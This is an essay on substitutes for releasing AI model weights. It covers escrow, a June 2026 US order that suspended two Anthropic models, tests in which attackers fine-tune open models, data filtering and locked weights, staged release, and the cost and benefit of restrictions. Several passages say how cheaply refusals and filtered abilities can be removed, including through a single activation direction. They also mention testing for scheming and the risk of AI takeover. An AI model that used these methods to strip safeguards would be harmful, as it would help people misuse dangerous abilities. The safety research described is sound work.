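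Escrow protects customers if the developer disappears or breaks its promise. The developer deposits the encrypted weights and the software that runs them with an independent agent, who releases them under agreed conditions. To avoid relying on one person, the developer can split the decryption key among several trustees. Suppose the key is 7 and the developer picks the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. Three trustees receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22. Any two can recover the key, f(0), from their shares. The first two, for example, calculate 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. Real schemes use remainders and much larger numbers, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

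The escrow agent has to check that the deposited model is the one customers are using, for example by comparing its answers with those of the live service. The conditions for releasing the weights should be ones an outsider can verify, such as 30 days without service, because a condition such as "an unreasonable price" would lead to a lawsuit. Bankruptcy is harder to handle, because creditors may claim the weights as an asset.

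A public release would defeat the purpose of a weight restriction, so the trustees could give the key to an enclave that is run by a replacement host and keeps the weights sealed. Customers would keep the service and any adapters they had trained for it. But every deposit is another copy that a thief could target, and the replacement host would need permission from whatever authority restricts the weights.

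### The ban of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, but kept its other models available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Fable had been on sale for three days, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian report. Sessions in progress ended in errors, and programs that called Fable through the API stopped working. New sessions opened with the customer's default model or Opus 4.8.

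The government acted after a partner company reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the Commerce Department let some approved organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Customers began to regain access on 1 July. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

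None of the technical protections could have guaranteed a foreign customer's access. A fixed version doesn't help if the provider isn't allowed to serve it. Any American host with a licence could have received the same order. A sealed copy abroad with a 30-day lease, renewed on 11 June, would have kept running until the ban ended, but Anthropic would probably have had to tell the site to stop. Trustees in the United States could hardly have released a key to the people the order excluded. A government that restricts weights also might not allow a deposit abroad.

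Better engineering could have reduced the harm to everyone else. A provider that had already verified its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans. Verifying nationality is harder than checking who logs in, because a company's internal tools may pass a foreign employee's requests to the model automatically, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. The article also advises companies to check which model their software calls and which it uses if that one is unavailable. A firm that had already tested its software with Opus 4.8 could have switched within minutes.

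A downloaded model would have kept running. For this reason, the Hindustan Times' July editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* values open weights as protection against one government switching off another country's AI overnight. Open weights protect users less against their own government, as the Homeland Security order on DeepSeek showed.

Laws on how governments issue such orders could protect users of hosted models. Anthropic wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The process could include a notice period for existing customers. With 30 days' notice, nobody would have lost access to Fable in June, because the government lifted the order after 18 days. But if the danger had been as serious as officials feared, the notice period would have left the model available to attackers for those 30 days.

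## Restricting fewer models and fewer capabilities

Hosted services, sealed copies and contracts are meant to help people who lose access to a model's weights. Governments and developers can also withhold fewer weights, so that fewer users need a substitute. Testing can identify the few models that are dangerous enough to withhold, which allows the others to stay open. Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability from a model and publish the modified version.

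### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. For an open-weight model that figure means little, because anyone can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore played the attacker against OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before its release:

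1. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.
2. They removed the refusals with extra reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
3. They trained it in two dangerous fields. In biology, it learned to use a web browser on questions from expert datasets. In cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden text.
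4. They compared the result with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the attacked model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On tests run by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 model. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. Neither the attacked model nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model stayed below the High capability level in both fields, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published the weights.

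Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But they used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the missing biology texts through further pretraining, so a better attacker might have made the model more capable.

Thinking Machines used a similar process for Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines found that both models gave no more help than existing open ones, even without their refusals. This is weaker evidence about a determined attacker than OpenAI's finding, because Thinking Machines doesn't describe any extra training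 in dangerous fields.

The two companies also judged the results against different standards. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a fixed danger level as well as with other open models. Thinking Machines mainly looked at whether Inkling would add risk beyond the open models already available. Comparing a model with those already available avoids withholding it when an equally dangerous one can be downloaded, but it can allow risk to rise with each release. If every release may score two points above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills, ten releases in a row can raise the score by 20 points without any of them failing. Wallace and colleagues warn against this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk too.

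*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment for open-weight models. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Size as a stand-in for danger

Officials can apply a threshold on size or training computation cheaply because they don't have to run the model, but it is a poor measure of danger. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times the size of others. They accept that much larger models are often more capable but call size an imperfect proxy. Kimi K3 is large enough to fall under China's draft rules, yet it trailed the leading Western models by a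 wide margin on cybersecurity tests.

Small specialised models cause the opposite error. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from the sequences of proteins instead of from text. Developers usually publish the weights of biological models like these, and misuse could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The largest one in the study has 3 billion parameters, and its training covered about 315 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is

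6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or less than one ten-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold that both American and Chinese officials have written into rules.

A threshold works better as a trigger for testing than for restriction. If five models cross it and tests clear four, users lose access to one set of weights instead of five. Testing a model with the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker would cost at least $1 million in computing. A large laboratory can afford that, but a university probably can't, so a government that requires the tests may have to pay for some of them. Biological models would need a separate trigger based on their training data or purpose.

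The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, is similar. It covers only models whose risky abilities approach or match the frontier, so that the rest of the open ecosystem faces no extra burden. It calls for more cautious limits for these models than for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor or correct an open model after release. Some models that would be acceptable behind an API would therefore stay closed, even with good tests.

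### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model fails the test, its developer can try to make a version that passes. The hard part is making the model's safeguards difficult to undo by modifying its weights, a property called tamper resistance. Researchers usually measure it by the number of fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights) needed to undo the safeguards.

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have a poor record. Their designers often report that a defence survives fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack them. This is probably because the later training suppresses knowledge without removing it, so an attacker only has to recover it.

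O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the model. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set. A small language model then read the rest and removed those on topics close to biological weapons. This step took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped it and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training text.

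The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied the filtering between them. They tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for a test of dangerous biology knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that a model could answer without reading the question. In a harder format, where the model can't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

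The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied later in training. They also did not regain the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly broke the other defences. Honest users are therefore less likely to remove the safeguard by accident.

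The ten thousand steps used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06% of the amount in the models' original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of undoing the filter is under $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle, because researchers spent over $200,000 building the test questions and matching documents, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to get.

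That obstacle disappears when the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on a public database after removing the virus proteins. The filter worked better in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% of the normal improvement at predicting the effects of mutations in virus proteins, but 99% of the improvement for other proteins. However, fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing, even for the largest model.

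The compute needed to undo the filter grew roughly in proportion to model size. It took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ for one 4.6 times as large. If that trend continued, undoing the filter on a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, though nobody has tested this. Even if the estimate is right, the price would deter hobbyists more than groups that can already pay for a laboratory.

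*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering. At intervals during pretraining, it reverses the sign of the usual weight update for text on the unwanted subject, which pushes the model away from learning it. The paper tests this with medical knowledge as a stand-in for the unwanted subject. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved in larger models. An attack that cost $100 would still cost only about $2,000 after a twentyfold increase, so the method helps most if the right text is scarce.

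### Where filtering has failed

OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss is the main counterexample. The company filtered out text about hazardous biology and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which scored about the same on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on dangerous biology, so the cuts had made no clear difference.

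The two results may not conflict. Halving a dataset removes a fact only if every document that contains it is in the discarded half. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed every document their filter flagged. They also compared models that were identical apart from the filter, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. Casper and colleagues think the mixed results suggest that how well filtering works depends heavily on how a developer does it, and add that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare methods.

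A second weakness is harder to fix, because a filtered model can still use facts that it looks up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the matching abstracts. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its activations, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the documents.

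It is unclear how much an attacker gains this way. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. But experts search better than beginners, and models with knowledge of a subject may likewise search better than models without it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without such knowledge can use a search tool on complex tasks as well as one that has it.

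Legitimate users can also benefit when a filtered model looks things up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a hosted model could let trusted customers connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge. With open weights, a vaccine laboratory could similarly run the filtered model on its own machines and give it papers that the laboratory already has permission to hold. The laboratory's residual loss would then be the difference between using a model trained on virology and using one that has to look it up.

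### Why cyber skills are harder to remove

Thinking Machines hypothesizes that filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions make an experiment work, that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out for itself. It admits that a capable enough model might reconstruct some of what a developer filtered out. Filtering works less well against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than ordinary ones, perhaps because being rude or compliant doesn't require precise facts.

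Hacking depends much more on general skill. Someone who repairs a software flaw has to understand it well enough to exploit it, so a model learns both skills from the same text. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem. In the gpt-oss study, most of the model's failures on cyber tasks came from misjudging how long commands would take, using tools badly or giving up too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Developers who want better programming assistants will fix those faults, which will probably make the assistants better at hacking too.

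This limits how far filtering can narrow current restrictions, because worries about hacking prompted both the decision to withhold Mythos Preview and the June order against Fable 5. When a developer such as Tencent or Moonshot reduces a model's offensive cyber abilities before release, buyers and regulators can judge the result only if someone fine-tunes the published weights and measures how quickly the abilities return.

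### One set of weights with a locked part

Filtering takes an ability away from everyone, including the researchers who need it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, in which everyone downloads the same weights but only people with a secret key can use certain abilities.

The key is a list of weights to swap. A toy model that computes z = 3(2x + 1) gives 9 when x = 1. If a user swaps the 2 and the 3, the same numbers compute z = 2(3x + 1), which gives 8. In a real model the key exchanges parts of different layers, about 5% of all the weights. Swapping weights in a finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to prepare for the swap during training:

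1. The developer pretrains the model in both arrangements on public data. Only the keyed arrangement updates the swappable 5%, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the other 95%.
2. The developer then freezes the 95% and trains the swappable weights on the private data, in the keyed arrangement.

The loss in the second stage is L = L_private + βR, where R measures how much the public model's answers have changed and β sets the penalty for changing them.

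The team trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. With its key, the larger model learned Spanish, while its public version showed no improvement in the language. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, none of which its public version could recall. Preparing for the swap can add as little as 5% to the computation for pretraining. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would take up about 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for a LoRA adapter that does a similar job.

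The team also tested attacks on its own design. Fine-tuning the public version on half of the biographies revealed none of the others. Someone with 85% of the key could recover almost nothing. Checking the sizes of the weights roughly showed which ones the key moves, but not how it rearranges them.

These tests used hidden facts that nobody could find anywhere else. An attacker can find dangerous biology in other sources and teach it to the public version without the key, which the lock doesn't prevent. In the experiment, the public version learned the first half of the biographies about as fast as an ordinary model did. A developer would also have to filter the public training data, since the public version can learn anything in it.

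The key is 266 kilobytes, small enough to email, and a leaked key would permanently unlock every copy of the model. In the sealed deployments of the previous sections, a customer's next key request can be refused, but a published model doesn't send key requests. El Feghali and colleagues say that the design has no security proof and needs testing with stronger attacks, larger models and more realistic secrets. The larger model they trained has about 1/3,000 as many parameters as a two-trillion-parameter model. TaylorMLP also looked secure until outsiders attacked it.

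### Releasing in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can widen access gradually and stop if something goes wrong. Thinking Machines describes several stages that use the hosted services covered earlier, but doesn't treat them as a fixed sequence that must end with open weights. It leaves open what evidence should justify each step and what should halt progress, and plans to publish a fuller framework. The last two columns below are engineering judgement based on the tests in this section.

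| Stage | What it adds | Evidence for going further | What would halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting by vetted defenders | Time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model | Owners of important systems have fixed the serious flaws | Defenders find flaws faster than owners can fix them |
| Fine-tuning by vetted defenders | Defensive tools, such as filters for dangerous requests | The worst fine-tuned version stays below a fixed danger level | A fine-tuned version crosses that level |
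| White-box access for safety researchers | Knowledge of how the safeguards fail | Outside attackers can't restore a removed ability within a set budget | Someone restores it cheaply |
| Monitored public use | Patterns of misuse that testers didn't foresee | The misuse would do little harm without the host's filters | Only the host's filters prevent serious harm |
| Public weights | Local use, free modification and permanent access | None needed | Nothing can |

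White-box access is valuable because researchers learned much of what they know about weak safeguards from open models. For example, they found that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its activations, so an attacker can remove the refusals without any training.

Monitored public use gives the weakest evidence, because an attacker who expects the weights within months has good reason to wait rather than do anything suspicious on a service that keeps logs. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who offers fine-tuning as a step towards open release would typically leave training data unrestricted to see more realistic misuse. This would also let some attackers build harmful models, at least until the provider closed their accounts.

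Releasing a model in stages also delays its weights. If there are four stages before the weights come out and each lasts two months, a model that was four months behind the frontier when its developer finished it will be about a year behind when people can download it. The hosted stages give some users access to the model during those eight months. Thinking Machines recognises that the stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

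Developers have no common standard that would make one developer's decision apply to the others. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after little testing. A slow, careful release then protects nobody, and the careful developer loses users. A government that wants staged release to work would have to set the danger levels and attack budgets for all developers in its jurisdiction.

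After the last stage, only weak remedies are left. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends removing the official download if a problem appears, which slows the spread, and publishing a safer replacement to give people a reason to switch. The institute's researchers rate full-access audits, including malicious fine-tuning, and careful choice of training data as the two most important precautions, and both have to happen before release.

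Withholding weights is easier to reverse than releasing them. A model that could break into thousands of systems in April may be much less dangerous a year later, if owners have repaired the flaws it finds and stronger models are already public. A restriction could set a date on which evaluators must repeat the tests. Without one, users could miss out on the benefits of the weights long after the danger had passed.

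## Deciding whether the substitutes are good enough to act on

Malicious fine-tuning gives a government some idea of how dangerous a model's weights could be. To decide whether to withhold them, officials also need to know how much users would lose even with the substitutes. The tests described here illustrate how to measure that loss, and their pass marks are invented.

### Redoing published studies

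CSET's 258 papers that required a model's weights are a good starting point. A test of a research substitute could go like this:

1. Draw 60 of the papers at random.
2. Choose a model whose weights are public and put it behind the substitute, as if its developer were keeping the weights secret.
3. Give one team the weights and another team only the substitute. Both try to reproduce the main result of every study, with the same limits on time and money.
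4. Record whether each attempt succeeded, what it cost, how many days it took and which requests the provider refused.

The test needs a team with the weights because some studies will fail even with full access, for example when a paper leaves out a detail. If that team reproduces 50 of the 60 studies, and the team with the substitute reproduces 40 of those 50, the substitute's success rate is 80%. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 89%. The sample would probably include at most one hardware-benchmarking study, since CSET found only three, so testers would have to add papers on the rarer uses.

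Cost and delay need their own limits. If a typical study takes 10 days with the weights and 25 days through the substitute, and 12 of those 25 days are spent waiting for approval, the provider should hire more reviewers before it improves the software.

A test like this would show whether researchers can do as much through a service like Tinker as Redwood Research expects, and how far newer services have overcome the limits that Miller and colleagues found in 2025.

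Testing a substitute on published studies makes it look better than it is, because the testers already know which method worked. A researcher on a new problem may try ten methods and need approval for each, so the test should include some unpublished projects. The testers should also use ordinary customer accounts, or the provider may give them special treatment.

Other uses need other tests:

| Use | Illustrative test | Illustrative pass mark |
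|---|---|---|
| Processing confidential data | Put fake patient records in requests and pay attackers, including the host's own administrators, to find them | Nobody recovers a record in three months |
| Working without a connection | Unplug a sealed copy of the model | It runs until its lease ends, then stops |
| Access for small customers | Apply as a clinic, a university group and a start-up | Nine in ten get a decision within two weeks |
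| Keeping one version | Repeat the same prompts every month and compare the answers statistically | No confirmed change in a year |
| Surviving withdrawal | Switch the service off without warning and move customers to a replacement host | Customers are working again within a day |

A separate group should try to copy the weights through each substitute. If they succeed, the substitute may still serve users very well, but the restriction will no longer prevent any harm.

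### Turning the results into a cost

Suppose users would lose 100 units of value a year if a model's weights were withheld and they had no substitutes. This loss already accounts for the best open model they could still download. The 100 and the figures in the calculations that follow are invented.

| Use | Loss without substitutes | Share that substitutes restore | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
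| Fine-tuning | 40 | 80% | 8 |
| Studying the model's internals | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Confidential and local use | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Competition and permanent access | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 60% | 40 |

To estimate the share restored, testers would have to ask users how much each result matters to them, as well as measure the success rate. A study that succeeds after a long delay is less valuable than one that succeeds promptly, and one failed project may matter more than ten successful ones.

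Engineers can use the last column to decide what to work on next. Perfect fine-tuning would recover only 8 more units, while 15 remain to be recovered for confidential and local use.

### Comparing the cost with the harm prevented

A restriction is worth imposing if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost to users. The substitutes in the example cut that cost from 100 to 40, which has a different effect in each of these cases:

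| Case | Harm really prevented | Result without substitutes | Result with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials judge the harm correctly | 70 | 0 (no restriction; imposing one would lose 30) | +30 |
| Officials impose the restriction regardless of cost | 20 | −80 | −20 |
| Officials judge the harm to be 70 | 10 | 0 (no restriction) | −30 |

In the first case, the restriction is worthwhile only with the substitutes. In the second, it is a mistake with or without them, but they cut the net loss from 80 to 20. In the third, officials would have rejected the restriction at a cost of 100, but because they overestimated the harm, they accept it at a cost of 40, for a net loss of 30.

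Let a, b and c be the chances of the three cases, in the order of the table. On average, having substitutes changes the result by

30a + 60b − 30c,

so they do more good than harm if c is less than a + 2b. If a and b are each 20% and c is 10%, the average gain is 6 + 12 − 3 = 15, and the substitutes are worth building if they cost less than 15. This leaves out their value to customers of models that developers keep closed anyway.

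### Estimating the harm

The harm is much harder to estimate than the cost. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed ones.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if the models were closed and had good safeguards. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 a year, and reaching 100,000 takes about 0.33%, so his estimate seems to require a higher chance or deadlier pandemics. He calls it quite uncertain.

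If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of having the weights instead of hosted access to the same model were that large.

He nevertheless thought releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because they help researchers outside AI companies work on keeping powerful AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths. He would not campaign for such releases, and he advised others who worry most about a takeover not to campaign against them. He accepted that the sacrifice probably wouldn't make sense to someone who expected governments and companies to handle later risks reasonably well.

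Substitutes could reverse Greenblatt's conclusion even if his estimate of deaths stayed the same. He wrote that open weights would have substantially smaller benefits if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Fine-tuning and white-box services would provide some of that access.

Other measures can reduce the harm too. Greenblatt thought better screening by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not once AI could substantially help with advanced bioweapons research. If screening cut the harm in the first case from 70 to 30, a restriction with drawbacks of 40 would no longer be worthwhile. Officials should estimate the harm that would remain after precautions with fewer drawbacks.

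### The debate in the summer of 2026

In June 2026, before the industry campaign began, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu wrote that a ban on open models would be a grave mistake. They accepted that open models approaching the frontier were worth monitoring, but saw them as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI for start-ups, universities and firms. They also warned that American limits would push other countries towards Chinese models.

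In July, as Washington considered limits on Chinese models, technology companies published a joint letter defending open-weight AI. The letter initially had 25 signatories, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined.

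The letter, published in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights lower prices and let customers control their data and avoid being locked into one supplier. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes another statement, published two days before the letter, that asked for safeguards based on a model's abilities, users and deployment rather than on whether its weights are public.

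Substitutes can meet some of the letter's demands, but a firm would not own the model it had improved, and outside researchers would need permission to examine it.

Dario Amodei replied on behalf of Anthropic, which he said had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks the testing would have to include China to be effective.

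Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions.

His position does not settle what should happen to an open model that fails. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the reviews would be ineffective unless the government banned models that failed, although he also calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, a testing rule could soon block the release of the strongest open models, and their users would need substitutes even without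 a general ban on open weights.

### Preparing before a crisis

Engineers need years to build and test a private inference service or a reliable sealed deployment, but a government can restrict a model in a day. If an attack makes officials want a restriction, they will have to use whatever substitutes already exist. Building substitutes early keeps the option of a restriction open without committing anyone to it.

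Astral Codex Ten predicts that the government will ban open-weight AI in a panic after the first serious incident, perhaps a costly wave of hacking or a small biological attack. It is neutral on open weights and doesn't recommend a ban now, so that supporters have a chance to show that defenders can cope. In *Locked Down*, Leicht also expects governments to tighten control whether or not outsiders approve. If these predictions are right, the second case in the table is fairly likely, and substitutes help most in that case.

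Governments can also wait for evidence before imposing restrictions. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Sophie proposes four levels of intervention against the biological risks of open models. The first three would apply only if the government had concluded that the risk was unacceptable, for example after standard tests. She hopes safeguards for open models will improve enough that none of these interventions is needed.

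### Whether lower costs invite unwise restrictions

One objection to building substitutes at all, based on the third case in the table, is that if users complain less, officials may impose restrictions they would otherwise have rejected. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the effect of government restrictions on innovation and liberty is a greater risk than open models themselves.

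There is some evidence that the costs of restrictions hold officials back. In November, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. According to the report, which Hindustan Times carried as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. If the substitutes were better, a ban might anger industry less, and officials might choose one.

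A less costly restriction may last longer, and so cost more in total. For example, a restriction that costs 100 units a year but is dropped after a month of protest costs about 8 in total, while one that costs 40 a year and lasts a year costs 40. Leicht expects harsh measures to be replaced by milder ones that then stay in force.

Supporters of substitutes can reply that officials also make mistakes when restrictions are costly. If officials judge the harm to be 120 when it is really 10, they will restrict access with or without substitutes, and the loss is 90 without them and 30 with them. Misjudgements this large are most likely after a frightening incident. Officials may also ignore the cost altogether, especially when it falls on small clinics and university groups with little influence.

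Keeping restrictions painful is also an unreliable way to stop bad ones, because users suffer whether or not the pain changes anyone's mind. Independent tests of the model, a published estimate of the harm and an expiry date for the restriction would address bad restrictions directly. Still, the objection is serious where officials weigh the downsides of restrictions carefully but have poor evidence about harm. A government that funds substitutes in that situation should also fund better tests of how dangerous models are.

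### Weights that are already public or released abroad

Critics also object that a restriction can't work once anyone has published the weights. Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, says people share published weights worldwide "in minutes", so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

For weights that are already public, the objection is mostly right. A restriction on a new model can still prevent harm if the model is more dangerous than anything people can download. But if a foreign developer later publishes an equally capable model, the restriction prevents little further harm and should end. Users also lose little from it by then if they are allowed to use the foreign model. If the government also bans the foreign model, attackers can still get it, while honest users lose 100 without substitutes, or 40 with them, and almost no harm is prevented.

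MacCarthy replies that a ban can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make a banned model hard for ordinary firms to find. He accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore facilities, and he wants cooperation with China. China may limit releases for its own reasons. Ding and Anderson report that its draft export rules would ban AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. However, developers in other countries could still publish equally dangerous weights.

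Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without good alternatives can move risk somewhere less visible, because users may turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers or smuggled equipment. His evidence is indirect and includes two examples that did not involve restricted weights. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools.

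Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more people where someone can audit them. He would rather leave weights open and build checks into the chips that run them, but admits that chips already in use would stay outside such a system for years.

The earlier calculation can also account for evasion. If a restriction would prevent harm worth 70 with full compliance, but a share d of that harm happens anyway through evasion, it prevents 70(1 − d). At a cost of 40, the restriction is no longer worthwhile once d exceeds about 43%. Substitutes mainly persuade honest users to comply, so they may do little to reduce evasion by the determined attackers who cause most of the harm.

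How easily attackers can evade a restriction depends partly on the model's size. Gomes compares weights with encryption software, which the United States failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s. Leicht thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres and heavy investment. His argument applies better to a model that needs 64 chips than to a compressed one that runs on a laptop.

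### Services that disappear after users depend on them

If a substitute works well, users may give up their own machines and staff, and then lose access to the substitute. OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service, and the June order led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality in real time.

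A safety restriction can also limit what a service will do even while it is still available. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that commercial models often refuse requests from authorised security testers, even when the testers have a contract and written permission. The firm wants tiered access with real accountability, and warns against depending on services that a company can downgrade without notice.

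The expected loss from a restriction should include the chance that the substitutes will be withdrawn. Suppose the substitutes have a chance w of disappearing each year, which would raise the loss from 40 back to 100. The expected loss is then 40 + 60w, so a restriction that prevents harm worth 70 is still worthwhile if w is below 50%. If users have dismantled their own systems by then and would lose 160, the expected loss is 40 + 120w, and w has to be below 25%.

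Escrow and contracts can make a service less likely to fail and limit the damage if it does, and users can keep an older open model ready. A government could also make the restriction depend on the substitute by repeating the acceptance tests every year and requiring the developer to license another host if the service fails. A rule that lifted the restriction instead would be less credible, because officials are unlikely to publish weights they consider dangerous just because a company has closed a service.

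### Control in a few hands

Any substitute that lets a developer refuse or revoke access gives companies control over users, and the government could gain that control too. Leicht worries that American policy will move into intelligence agencies, where outsiders can't check the evidence behind a refusal. Astral Codex Ten compares owning open weights to being a free farmer and renting a company's AI to being a serf.

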